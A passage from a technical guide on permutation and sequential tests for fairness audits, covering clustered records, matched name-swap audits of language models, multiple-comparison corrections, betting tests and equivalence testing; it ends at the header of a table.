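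Shuffling single photos splits each person's photos between the two groups, so the shuffled gaps vary as if all 5,000 photos were independent. The observed gap has a standard deviation √5.9 = 2.43 times that of the shuffled gaps. A test at the 5% level therefore rejects when the observed gap is more than 1.96/2.43 = 0.81 of its own standard deviations from zero, which happens 42% of the time when the classifier performs equally well on both groups.

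The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Records per person | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 6% | 9% |
| 10 | 6% | 16% | 31% |
| 50 | 11% | 42% | 62% |
| 200 | 26% | 67% | 80% |

Collecting more photos of the same people makes the test worse. Shuffling within true labels does not help, and neither does studentizing with the usual formula, which also treats records as independent. Ordinary regression has the same weakness. In simulations in *Consequences of ignoring clustering in linear regression*, a regression that ignored clusters rejected a true null hypothesis about 70% of the time when the within-cluster correlation was about 0.30 and the explanatory variable was continuous.

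The problem is small if few people have repeat records. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of how numerical settings affect fairness audits, has a test set of 13,998 patients, of whom 3,266 contribute more than one record. Accounting for the repeat records changed each count of test verdicts by at most one, and the choice between pooled and Wald statistics had a larger effect.

### Shuffling whole people

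The remedy is to shuffle group labels among people, so that all of a person's records get the same label. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls the underlying assumption whole-block exchangeability. Hoeffding's proof then applies with people in place of records, however strongly one person's records are correlated.

The sharp null now covers everything about a person's records, including their number. If one group has more records per person, the shuffled groups generally won't reproduce that difference. Nevalainen, Larocque and colleagues (2018), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data*, therefore allow label swaps only between clusters of the same size when each cluster, here one person's records, belongs to a single group. They note that this may leave few possible shuffles.

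An auditor with many people can instead studentize the gap with a standard error that treats people as the independent units. For a group with n records and error rate q̂, let eᵢ be person i's number of errors minus q̂ times that person's number of records. The estimated variance of q̂ is then

Σ eᵢ² / n², summing over the people in the group.

The auditor has to recompute the statistic in every shuffle, and it is reliable only if no one person dominates a group. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, similarly notes that randomization tests on clusters can fail when the two sets of clusters differ systematically, particularly when a few clusters strongly influence the result.

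Shuffling people instead of records allows few distinct shuffles when there are few people. With three people in each group there are 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10, even with 1,000 photos of each person. With four people in each group there are 70 ways, and the smallest p-value is 0.029. *Multi-level block permutation* describes some loss of power as unavoidable but likely to be small in large data sets. Much of the power lost by no longer shuffling records came from rejecting too many true null hypotheses, since a test that rejects 42% of them will also detect many real gaps.

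Some methods are designed for very few clusters. *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (Hagemann, 2019) adjusts the level of a permutation test to allow for some clusters being much more variable than others. The adjusted test performs well with at least four clusters in one group and a similar number in the other. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (2018) describes a test that works with three clusters in each group. Both tests need large clusters.

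### An audit of students' answers

*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (September 2026) shuffles whole students. It audits knowledge-tracing models, which estimate from a student's past answers whether the next one will be correct. The larger of its two data sets, Eedi, has 3.1 million test predictions for 23,795 students, or about 130 each. With that many predictions per student, a within-student correlation of just 0.02 would make a test that shuffled single answers reject a true null hypothesis about 30% of the time.

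When the audit compared students eligible for free school meals with other students, all four models had a p-value of 1/201, the smallest that 200 shuffles allow. ABROCA was 0.018 to 0.023, and AUC was about two points lower for the eligible students. The groups contain 1,702 and 5,085 students, so the number of shuffles, rather than the number of students, limits the p-value.

The other data set, from the Open University, has only seven or eight predictions per student. All four models showed a gender difference there, with p-values of 0.025 or less. But even when students are shuffled correctly, the result can depend on which scores count as a correct answer. Here the difference was significant for every model when the pass mark was 40 or 70 and for none when it was 60.

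The audit did shuffle single answers to test individual mathematics topics. It found significant differences in 39 of 195 topics, but calls this an upper bound because the test ignored the correlation between answers from the same student.

### Comparisons that share a face

In one-to-one face matching, a system compares two photos and decides whether they show the same person. The false rejection rate is the share of same-person pairs that the system rejects, and the false acceptance rate is the share of different-person pairs that it accepts. Each same-person pair belongs to one person, so for false rejections the test can shuffle group labels between people, keeping each person's pairs together. A different-person pair belongs to two people, each of whom also appears in many other pairs, so these pairs cannot be divided into independent clusters.

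Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, give the variance of the false acceptance rate when each of G people has the same number of photos. Let Y₁₂ be the share of comparisons between persons 1 and 2 that the system wrongly accepts. The variance is

2/(G(G − 1)) × Var(Y₁₂) + 4(G − 2)/(G(G − 1)) × Cov(Y₁₂, Y₁₃).

The first term is what the variance would be if all pairs of people were independent. The second term is there because some pairs share a person, as (1, 2) and (1, 3) do. If r is the correlation between two pairs that share a person, the true variance is 1 + 2(G − 2)r times the first term. With r = 0.05, that factor is 5.8 for 50 people and about 51 for 500. Adding people makes the estimate more precise, but much more slowly than if the pairs were independent.

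Some common bootstraps don't account correctly for people shared between comparisons. The subsets bootstrap resamples people and includes every comparison that involves a sampled person. It therefore weights each comparison by only one of its two people, and in large samples it estimates the variance at about a quarter of its true value. As a result, a 95% interval covers the true rate only about 67% of the time. The vertex bootstrap resamples people and uses only comparisons between the sampled people, which gives the right variance in large samples. Fogliato and colleagues found that it works well unless the error rate is close to zero. Only a Wilson interval (a standard interval for proportions) with a variance adjusted for shared people was reliable in all their settings.

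To compare two groups, an auditor can shuffle group labels among people and recompute each group's false acceptance rate from the comparisons between its members. Tests for network data have relabeled people or other nodes this way since the 1960s, according to *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression* (2026), which also describes studentizing to make such tests more robust. The test is exact only if comparisons across the two groups behave like those within each group. If the system rarely confuses people from different groups, every shuffled group contains many easily distinguished pairs that neither real group has, so the shuffled gaps don't show how much the real gap would vary.

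Records can also belong to two kinds of cluster at once. If 200 students answer the same 50 questions, each answer shares a student with 49 others and a question with 199 others. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (Guo, Toulis and Wang, 2026) develops a permutation test for regressions on such data. The test arranges the errors that remain after the regression accounts for the known variables in a table, with a row for each student and a column for each question. It assumes that reordering whole rows or whole columns doesn't change the errors' joint distribution. This holds if every error is the sum of a student effect, a question effect and independent noise.

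The test reorders whole rows and whole columns. For each reordering, it removes the influence of the variables the auditor wants to adjust for from both the original and the reordered data. The statistic for the real data therefore varies slightly between reorderings, and the test uses its smallest value. This makes the test somewhat conservative, but its guarantee holds for any number of rows and columns. The basic version assumes that both groups' errors are equally scattered, though Guo and colleagues describe an extension that relaxes this assumption. If every student answered the same questions and the auditor has nothing to adjust for, shuffling students is enough, because each question affects both groups alike.

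### Matched sets

In the examples so far, each person belongs to one group. An auditor of a language model can instead submit the same profile several times, changing only the name so that it signals a different race or gender. The versions of each profile form a matched set that includes every group.

When each profile is scored under names from every group, ignoring the clusters makes the test too cautious. Nevalainen and colleagues show that ignoring clusters can make a test either too cautious or too quick to reject, depending on the design. Here, a strong candidate gets high scores under every name, so the candidate's quality cancels out of the gap between groups. Shuffling labels across all profiles puts that variation back into the shuffled gaps. If differences between profiles account for 77% of the variance in scores, a two-group test at the 5% level would reject a true null hypothesis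 only about once in 20,000 audits. It would also miss most real effects.

The solution is to shuffle labels only within each set. When each profile appears under two names and the decision is yes or no, this is the exact McNemar test. Only profiles that get different decisions under the two names affect the result. If there are 20 such profiles and the first name does better in 15 of them, the two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least that uneven in 20 fair coin tosses, or 0.041.

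Some audits report only how often the decision changes with the name, but language models also give different answers to identical inputs. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The rate ranged from 2.2% for decisions about moving a patient to intensive care up to 17.9% for decisions about advising caution with controlled substances.

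They also show that the rate of changed decisions is a poor measure of bias. Suppose a model recommends intensive care 50% of the time for one name and 60% for the other. Two runs with the same name disagree 50% of the time for the first name and 48% for the second, an average of 49%. Runs with different names disagree 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 50% of the time. A 10-point bias adds only one point because the increase is the square of the bias. The McNemar test uses the direction of each change, which the rate ignores.

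### AgentFairBench

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) uses matched sets of six, one for each combination of three races (White, Black and Hispanic) and two genders. The models give each job application, loan or medical triage case a score and a decision. The paper treats the score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the profile, an effect of the group and random noise. If the group has no effect, the six scores in a set differ only by noise, so they are exchangeable and the within-set shuffle is exact.

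The test also needs a statistic that changes when names are shuffled within a set. Morla and colleagues average each group's scores across sets and take the range of those six averages, which changes when the names move. Taking the range of the six scores within each set and averaging it over all sets would not work, because shuffling only changes which name goes with which score. If the scores are 68, 70, 71, 72, 74 and 75, the range is 7 however the names are arranged. Every shuffle then gives the same statistic as the real data, so p is always 1.

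In an earlier draft of their paper, they also misinterpreted the score range. They compared the six-group range with the difference between two runs on identical input and took the ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial disparity. But the range of six draws is larger on average than the difference between two, even if all come from the same distribution. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected range of six draws is 2.53σ and the expected difference between two is 1.13σ, so the ratio is about 2.25 with no group effect. The corrected version compares the six-group range with the range of six scores built from repeated runs.

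The published results cover 7,909 decisions by four models, three from one vendor plus the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B. The shuffle test used 10,000 shuffles for each of 34 combinations of model, domain and type of instruction. Four combinations, all in hiring, were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In each, names signaling white men had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. In two others, the scores were spread more widely than noise would predict, but the shuffle test found no consistent order among the groups.

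The evidence about which group differs is weaker than the evidence that some difference exists, because the test does not identify the group. Morla and colleagues note that white-male names came last in both the original 12 hiring profiles and the 12 added later, and give this a p-value of 0.028, which is (1/6)². That would be right if they had predicted the group in advance. Without such a prediction, the relevant figure is the chance that any one of the groups comes last in both sets, which is 1/6.

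### Names and prompts are clusters too

Each group in AgentFairBench has only five names. If a model treats one of them unusually badly, the test can reject even when the model has no systematic bias between groups. A cautious auditor can treat names as clusters and shuffle which names belong to which group. For two groups of five names, there are 252 possible assignments.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reused the AgentFairBench profiles with 40 names and a regression that gives each name its own effect. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Names signaling Black applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale than names signaling White applicants, which is broadly consistent with the small hiring effects in AgentFairBench.

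They also found an error in one of their checks. When they reworded the instructions, the advantage seemed to reverse, with Black names scoring 0.32 points lower. But in that part of the data, the Black and White names were on different profiles. Comparing the same profiles reduced the effect to 0.01. A matched design prevents this error only if the matched sets stay complete in every subset the auditor analyzes.

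Job postings can create the same kind of dependence. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) creates four pairs of résumés for each posting. If names never affect the model's output, a test that swaps the names within each pair separately is still exact. But a model might favor Black names for some postings and White names for others, with no difference on average. The four pairs for one posting then tend to differ in the same direction, so an auditor who wants to test the average effect should swap the names in all four pairs together.

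Shared wording can also link records. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, study surveys in which language models simulate consumers. To avoid depending on one phrasing, a survey may use several paraphrases of each message, but all the simulated consumers see the same paraphrases, so one that happens to be appealing moves all their answers in the same direction.

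To measure the effect, Helm and Priebe split 50 paraphrases of the same message about sneakers into two halves and tested whether simulated consumers preferred one half. Because the paraphrases all carry the same message, any preference is an accident of wording. With 50 consumers, a standard sign test, which treats consumers as independent, rejected the hypothesis of no preference 31% to 72% of the time for nine of the ten models. The tenth model always answered "yes". Helm and Priebe's permutation test averages over all consumers for each paraphrase and then randomly flips the sign of each paraphrase's average difference. It rejected the hypothesis 2% to 8% of the time for the same nine models.

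The number of paraphrases now limits the test. Five paraphrases allow only 32 sign patterns, so the smallest exact two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, and the test cannot reject at the 5% level. Helm and Priebe report rejections with five, possibly because their formula uses randomly sampled patterns and doesn't add one to the numerator and denominator. An auditor needs at least six paraphrases, and more is better. With ten consumers and 100 answers from each consumer per message, the test for one model had 52% power with five paraphrases repeated 20 times and 85% with 20 paraphrases repeated five times.

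A matched fairness audit uses the same prompt wordings for every group, so a paraphrase that raises all scores equally doesn't change the gap between groups. But if the wording changes how the model treats a group, for example because one version of the instructions mentions fairness, gaps measured with the same paraphrase are correlated. To draw a conclusion that applies beyond the exact prompts tested, the auditor can compute one gap per paraphrase and randomly flip the sign of each.

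## What changes with many groups or repeated audits?

An audit of six groups involves 15 pairs, and each pair could show a significant gap by chance. If the groups are large and equal in size and the classifier performs equally well on all of them, testing every pair at the 5% level produces at least one significant gap in about 37% of audits. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in a set of tests. Repeating an audit every month raises this rate in much the same way.

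### One test for all the groups

An auditor can first test whether the metric is the same in every group. Chung and Romano extend the studentized test to k groups for this purpose. Let θ̂ᵢ be the metric in group i and seᵢ its estimated standard error. Each group gets a weight uᵢ = 1/seᵢ², so precise estimates count for more. If θ̄ is the weighted average of the k estimates, the statistic is

T = Σ uᵢ (θ̂ᵢ − θ̄)², summing over the groups.

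With two groups, T is the square of the studentized gap. The auditor shuffles the group labels across all k groups and recomputes T, including its weights, after each shuffle. The test is exact if all the groups have the same distribution. If the groups are equal only on the metric, T and its permutation distribution both approach a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, so the test is valid in large samples. Shuffling only the positive records makes a test of equal false negative rates exact, as it does for two groups.

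Suppose the audit with 16 misses among 160 positive records in group A and 8 among 40 in group B also includes a group C, with 21 misses among 100 positive records. The weights are about 1,778, 250 and 603, the weighted average miss rate is 13.5%, and T is 6.6. The large-sample p-value is 0.036, so the auditor can reject the hypothesis that all three miss rates are equal.

The rejection does not show which rates differ. T adds up every group's distance from the average, so a large value can come from one unusual group or from several moderate differences. Here the classifier misses 20% in group B and 21% in group C, and the auditor cannot tell from the test whether B, C or both differ from A.

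### Testing each pair

To compare two groups, the auditor should shuffle group labels only between those two. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 positive records and a true miss rate of 30%, while group C has 800 positive records and a true miss rate of 5%. If the auditor shuffles all 1,000 records to test A against B, the shuffled groups have miss rates near the overall 10%, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The observed gap between A and B has a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so a 5% test rejects about 20% of the time even though the two groups have the same true rate.

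The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to control the familywise error rate. For m comparisons, the auditor rejects only when a p-value is at or below α/m, or equivalently multiplies every p-value by m and compares the result with α. The probability of at least one false rejection is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so it is at most α even if the tests are dependent. The table applies the correction to the three groups, with p-values from the normal approximation.

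| Pair | Gap in miss rates | p-value | After Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 points | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| A and C | 11 points | 0.020 | 0.059 |
| B and C | 1 point | 0.89 | 1 |

No pair is significant at the 5% level after the correction, even though the overall test rejected. Closed testing can have more power. As Ritzwoller and colleagues describe it, the method rejects a hypothesis only when 5% tests reject both that hypothesis and every combination of hypotheses that includes it. Any false rejection then requires rejecting the combination of all the true hypotheses, which happens at most 5% of the time.

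With three groups, any two equalities imply the third, so the only combined hypothesis is that all three groups are equal. The overall test has p = 0.036 and the test of A against C has p = 0.020, so the auditor can conclude that A and C differ.

With more groups, the same two steps do not control the familywise error rate. Suppose the classifier performs much worse on one of six groups and equally well on the other five. The overall test will almost certainly reject, and testing the ten pairs among the equal groups at 5% then produces at least one false rejection in about 29% of audits. Proper closed testing needs many more tests. By a counting rule that Hemerik gives as an exercise, there are 14 hypotheses to test for four groups and 202 for six. Testing some of them, such as "A equals B and C equals D", requires shuffling separately within each set of groups.

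### The number of shuffles

With 20 comparisons and an overall significance level of 5%, the Bonferroni correction requires p ≤ 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for each comparison. Since the smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1), no comparison can be significant with fewer than 399 shuffles, however large the performance gap.

Even 399 shuffles are too few in practice, because a comparison is then significant only if no shuffle produces a gap at least as large as the real one. If the p-value from all possible shuffles would be 0.001, that happens about 67% of the time. With 9,999 shuffles, the same comparison is significant almost every time. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* uses 200 shuffles, which would be enough for a Bonferroni correction for at most ten comparisons. An audit of all 45 pairs of ten groups needs at least 899 shuffles.

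### The maximum statistic

The Bonferroni correction allows for the worst case, in which false rejections never coincide. Correlated comparisons often produce false rejections together, so the chance of at least one is smaller than the Bonferroni bound. The maximum-statistic method, which Peter Westfall and Stanley Young published in 1993, estimates this chance from the shuffles. The steps below apply it to several metrics compared between the same two groups.

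1. Compute the studentized gap |t| for every metric on the real data.
2. Shuffle the group labels once, recompute every metric from that same shuffle, and record the largest |t|.
3. Repeat step 2 many times. Include the largest |t| from the real data in the list.
4. Take the 95th percentile of the list as the cutoff and reject equality for every metric whose real |t| exceeds it.
5. Remove the rejected metrics, recompute the maxima over the remaining ones, and repeat until no further metric passes.

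The auditor must compute all the metrics on the same shuffle, because this preserves the correlation between them. A stronger correlation lowers the cutoff.

Suppose an auditor compares false negative rates at 20 decision thresholds. Bonferroni uses a cutoff of 3.02 standard errors. If each pair of the 20 statistics has a correlation of 0.9, the maximum-statistic cutoff is about 2.5. For a true gap of 2.8 standard errors, which a single test would detect 80% of the time, power is about 41% with Bonferroni and 63% with the maximum statistic.

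The difference between the Bonferroni correction and the maximum-statistic method can be larger when there are few possible shuffles. Hemerik tests whether any of ten characteristics of five car models is related to fuel economy. Five cars have only 120 orderings, and the smallest p-value is 2/120. The Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.17, so nothing is significant at the 10% level, while the maximum-statistic method rejects two of the ten hypotheses.

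The method's exact guarantee requires that the metrics whose null hypotheses are true are jointly exchangeable. *Power improvements and exact shortcuts for closed permutation maxT testing* (Corradini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) points out that equal distributions for each outcome separately are not enough. Suppose two classifiers each have the same miss rate in both groups, but they miss the same people in group A and different people in group B. The shuffled data then have the wrong correlation between the classifiers' misses. This problem does not arise with the 20 thresholds. If the miss rates are equal at all of them, positive records in both groups have the same chance of scoring between any two neighboring thresholds, which determines the joint distribution.

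With few errors, many shuffles have the same largest statistic, and the test rejects too rarely. Corradini and colleagues break these ties with the second-largest statistic. A shuffle whose maximum equals the real data's maximum counts as at least as extreme only if its second-largest value is also at least as large as the real data's second-largest value. The refined test rejects every hypothesis the original rejects and keeps the same familywise error guarantee. It had more power in simulations with rare yes/no outcomes.

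### Overlapping subgroups

An auditor who crosses race, sex and age group gets dozens of subgroups, many of them tiny, and a person can belong to several at once. Cherian and Candès use the bootstrap to bound each subgroup's disparity, the difference between its average performance and a chosen target, such as the overall error rate. In large samples, all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability 1 − α, even for an infinite collection such as every possible age range. The bounds therefore remain valid when the auditor uses them to pick out the worst subgroups.

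Applying one margin of error to every subgroup, set so that the largest estimation error rarely exceeds it, fails when some subgroups are tiny. The estimate for a subgroup of three people can easily be 50 points off by chance, so tiny subgroups determine the largest error, and the bootstrap cannot estimate its distribution reliably. Even if it could, a subgroup of 3,000 people would get the same wide margin as the subgroup of three.

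Cherian and Candès first multiply each subgroup's error by its share of the population and again by its share of the sample. This shrinks the errors of tiny subgroups, so the bootstrap can estimate the distribution of the maximum. Undoing the multiplication afterward makes the margins too wide for small subgroups. A subgroup with 5% of the records gets a margin 100 times as wide as one with 50%, though its sampling noise is only about 3.2 times as large. They therefore rescale the errors before taking the maximum, so that for subgroups above a chosen size, such as 1% of the records, the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the subgroup's size.

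One of their simulations covered sub-intervals of a single feature, and the auditor wanted to certify every interval where the model's average error was truly below 0.5. With 400 records, the rescaled bounds certified 43% of these intervals and the original bounds certified 15%. The guarantee for the rescaled bounds was only approximate at that size. They were meant to all hold at once in 90% of trials, but did so in 84% of trials with 100 records and 88% with 1,600.

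To find harmed subgroups, Cherian and Candès use a less strict standard, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. They compute a bootstrap p-value for each subgroup and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest position j at which the p-value is at most jα/m, and flags every subgroup up to that position. On the COMPAS data, with α = 10%, they looked for subgroups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. The procedure flagged nearly every subgroup of defendants under 25.

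### Testing again as data arrive

Auditors of deployed systems often test again as new records come in. An auditor who tests halfway through data collection and again at the end, each time with the ordinary cutoff of 1.96, rejects a true null hypothesis about 8.3% of the time. Five evenly spaced tests raise this to about 14%. If each test uses a separate batch of new people, the rate rises faster, reaching 40% after ten batches.

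When the auditor plans the looks in advance, group-sequential designs control the overall false-positive rate by using stricter cutoffs. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the example of an O'Brien–Fleming design, which uses a high cutoff early and one close to the ordinary value at the end. For two looks at an overall level of 5%, the cutoffs are about 2.80 and 1.98.

Continuous monitoring has no fixed schedule. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of testing a stream of predictions.

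- The uncorrected method waits for a batch of a fixed size, runs a permutation test at level α, and starts a new batch if the test does not reject.
- The corrected method does the same but tests batch j at level α/2ʲ. These levels add up to at most α, so the familywise error rate is at most α over any number of batches.
- The betting test updates its evidence after every pair of predictions and can stop at any time.

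### How the betting test works

Imagine a skeptic who bets against the classifier's fairness, starting with a wealth of 1. In each round, the auditor observes one person from each group. For miss rates, let Y_A and Y_B equal 1 if the classifier missed that person and 0 otherwise. The skeptic chooses a stake λ between −0.5 and 0.5 before seeing the results, and the wealth K then changes to

K_new = K_old × (1 + λ(Y_B − Y_A)).

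With a stake of λ = 0.2, wealth grows by 20% if the classifier misses only the person from group B, falls by 20% if it misses only the person from group A, and otherwise stays the same. If the miss rates are equal, gains and losses are equally likely, so wealth does not change on average at any stake. If group B's miss rate is higher, a suitable positive stake makes wealth grow exponentially.

The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when wealth reaches 1/α, or 20 for a 5% test. By Ville's inequality, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α in a fair game starting from 1 is at most α. If a player had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20, stopping there would give an average final wealth above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The bound holds over all times together, so the auditor may check the wealth after each record.

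The skeptic does not need to know the gap in advance, because an algorithm called online Newton step starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after each round. If the true miss rates are 10% and 20%, the best constant stake is about 0.385, and a skeptic using it would reach a wealth of 20 after about 150 pairs of positive records on average. The algorithm takes longer because it has to learn the stake. A fixed-size test needs 197 positive records per group for 80% power.

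To test six groups, the auditor can list them, play one betting game between each pair of neighbors in the list, and reject overall equality when the wealth in any of the five games reaches 5/α, which is 100 for α = 0.05. Like other overall tests, this one controls only the chance of rejecting when all six groups are equal.

### What the comparison found

Chugg and colleagues ran the tests on credit default, census and health insurance data. The models' average predictions differed between groups by about 3, 9 and 6 points, respectively. To measure type I error, they added this gap to the predictions for the group with the lower average, which made the averages equal but left the distributions different. For the credit and census data, they ran each setting 300 times at significance levels from 1% to 10%.

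The uncorrected permutation tests rejected fair models far more often than the chosen level allows. In a few settings they detected an unfair model sooner than betting, but only where their type I error rate was around 50% or higher. The corrected tests stayed within the chosen level when the data were stable but usually took longer than betting to detect a gap. Betting stayed within the level throughout and was almost always the fastest method at a given type I error rate.

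The correction makes gaps harder to detect because each test uses only its own batch and has a stricter level than the last. Suppose each batch's test would have a 50% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% level. With levels of 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, the chance of never detecting the gap is about 19%, even with unlimited batches. By the tenth batch, the level is about 0.005%, and the test needs at least 20,479 shuffles to produce a p-value that low. The betting test accumulates evidence across batches and eventually detects any constant gap.

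This comparison covers one simple way of repeating permutation tests. Chugg and colleagues did not include a group-sequential permutation test that pools all the records at each planned look, which would be a stronger competitor.

### When the model or the population changes

In another experiment, Chugg and colleagues used a fair model for the first 400 rounds and then switched to an unfair one. Even the corrected permutation tests had type I error rates above 10% in some runs, although the significance level was never above 10%. Chugg and colleagues attribute this to the loss of exchangeability.

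Suppose a software update raises the miss rate from 10% to 30% in both groups partway through a batch. Each group has 200 positive records, but 80% of group A's arrived before the update and only 20% of group B's did. The miss rates for the whole batch are then about 14% and 26%, and a shuffle test rejects about 85% of the time, even though the two groups had the same miss rate at every moment. Shuffling only among records from the same period avoids this problem, just as shuffling within hospitals removed the effect of the scanners.

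The betting test handles such changes because each round compares people from the same moment. Its null hypothesis is that the two groups' averages are equal in every round, even if those averages change between rounds. The test handles changes less well if one group's records arrive less often. Chugg and colleagues suggest waiting until both groups have new records and betting on each group's average, but those averages may combine records from before and after a change.

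### Later sequential tests

Newer work narrows the gap between the two approaches. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) shows how to convert any valid test with a fixed number of observations so that the auditor can stop at any time, and still get the original test's result if it runs to the end. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) proposes a practical version. At each step, the auditor calculates the probability that the final test would reject if the remaining data followed the null hypothesis, and stops when that probability is high enough. An auditor of miss rates would have to assume something about the miss rate the groups share to fill in the data not yet collected.

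Auditors can also use shuffling to accumulate evidence across batches. *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values* (2023) extends permutation tests to e-values, nonnegative numbers that average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. One simple e-value is a nonnegative statistic divided by its average over all shuffles. In the ten-person example, group B gets two of the four misses on average over the shuffles, so four misses in group B give an e-value of 2 and three give 1.5. The auditor multiplies e-values from independent batches, as with the skeptic's wealth, and rejects when the product reaches 20. A batch with no misses in group B would make the product zero permanently, so the auditor should use a statistic that is always positive.

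*Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) covers a different kind of procedure, which stops the shuffling early to save computing time on one fixed data set. These procedures do not make it safe to add new records and test again.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance of 5 points, using a likelihood ratio instead of shuffles. The audit can also end by accepting the model as compliant. For a 17-point gap in selection rates on the Adult data, it needed 191 queries on average. For a gap of 7.5 points in true positive rates, it reached no conclusion in 16 of 20 runs. The paper takes its stopping limits from a classical test of two simple hypotheses and does not claim an exact type I error rate.

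They also report that a fixed-size test judged the 7.5-point gap correctly every time. That comparison is less informative than it looks because the test used all 3,362 positive records in the pool, the same records that defined the correct answer.

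## What can an auditor conclude from the result?

The meaning of a rejection depends on the null hypothesis. If the auditor compared miss rates and shuffled only the positive records, a rejection is evidence that the groups' miss rates differ. If the auditor shuffled all records, it may reflect only a difference in how common the disease is in each group.

A small p-value does not mean that the gap is large. With 20,000 positive records per group, observed miss rates of 10% and 11% give p = 0.001. In the audit with 16 misses among 160 positive records in group A and 8 among 40 in group B, the gap was ten times as large, but p was 0.10.

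A rejection also does not show that group membership caused the gap. Nobody assigns people to demographic groups at random, so everything that differs between the groups, such as age, income or choice of hospital, is a possible cause.

### Case mix and faulty labels

Differences in case mix can also create a gap, as the two hospitals with different scanners did. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of advanced tumors and 30% of early ones in both groups. If 80% of group A's tumors are advanced and 40% of group B's are, the classifier misses 10% of group A's tumors and 20% of group B's. The higher miss rate still harms group B, but the remedy is to detect early tumors better rather than to correct for group.

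Some auditors change the metric to avoid this problem. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's account of how it audits its own product, rejects comparisons of approval rates because patients with different clinical needs can properly get different decisions. It compares error rates instead, but these also depend on case mix, as the tumor example shows.

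Wrong labels can also create an apparent difference between groups. Suppose each group has 100 sick people, 60 with severe disease and 40 with mild disease, and the classifier misses 5% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones. Its true miss rate is 15% in both groups. If doctors diagnose everyone in group A but only half of the mild cases in group B, the test data will list 80 sick people in group B, and the classifier will miss 9 of them, or about 11%. The classifier then appears to work better for group B, but only because 20 of the sick people in that group were not diagnosed.

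*Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a hospital algorithm that used health care costs as a stand-in for health needs and underestimated the needs of Black patients. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who also used cost as the true label would have measured only how well the algorithm predicted spending.

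### When the test does not reject

A small audit, like the one with 24 misses, can easily leave a large gap undetected, so a failure to reject is not evidence of fairness. Some auditors treat it as evidence anyway. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, tested five systems that check a selfie against an identity document. They called a system equitable if every group's false negative rate fell within bootstrap error bounds around the overall rate. One system, "Badger", wrongly rejected 14.3% of people overall, with a margin of 7.9 points, so it would have passed even if it had wrongly rejected 7% of one group and 22% of another.

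The bounds depend on the amount of data, not on a judgment about how much inequality is acceptable. A smaller study would have had wider bounds, so more systems would have passed. Fatima and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller size of the group with the darkest skin tones widened the margins, and that three systems came close to the upper bound for that group without crossing it.

### Testing against a tolerance

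To show that a gap is small, the auditor has to say what "small" means. Let Δ be the true metric gap and ε the largest gap the auditor is willing to tolerate. An equivalence test takes as its null hypothesis that the gap is at least ε in one direction or the other:

H₀: |Δ| ≥ ε, against H₁: |Δ| < ε.

The standard method is two one-sided tests (TOST). The first tests the null hypothesis that Δ is at least ε, the second the null hypothesis that Δ is at most −ε, and the auditor concludes that the gap is tolerable only if both are rejected. Each test can use the full 5% level. If the true gap is ε or more, the auditor wrongly calls it tolerable only if the first test rejects a true hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time. The same holds for the second test if the gap is −ε or less. The auditor can run both tests at once by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies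 entirely between −ε and ε.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends that regulators use an equivalence test because it puts the burden of proof on the firm. Under an ordinary test, a model passes unless the test detects a gap, which favors firms with little data and penalizes those with a lot. A firm with too little data fails an equivalence test.

An auditor who wants to prove harm needs the opposite null hypothesis:

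H₀: |Δ| ≤ ε, against H₁: |Δ| > ε.

A rejection now shows that the gap exceeds the tolerance, and whoever alleges a violation has to prove it. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, draw a similar distinction between certifying a violation, which prioritizes avoiding false accusations, and screening, which prioritizes avoiding missed violations.

The table applies a tolerance of 5 points to four audits, using the normal approximation.

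| Positive records, A / B | Observed miss rates, A / B | p-value for a gap of zero | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Conclusion about the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
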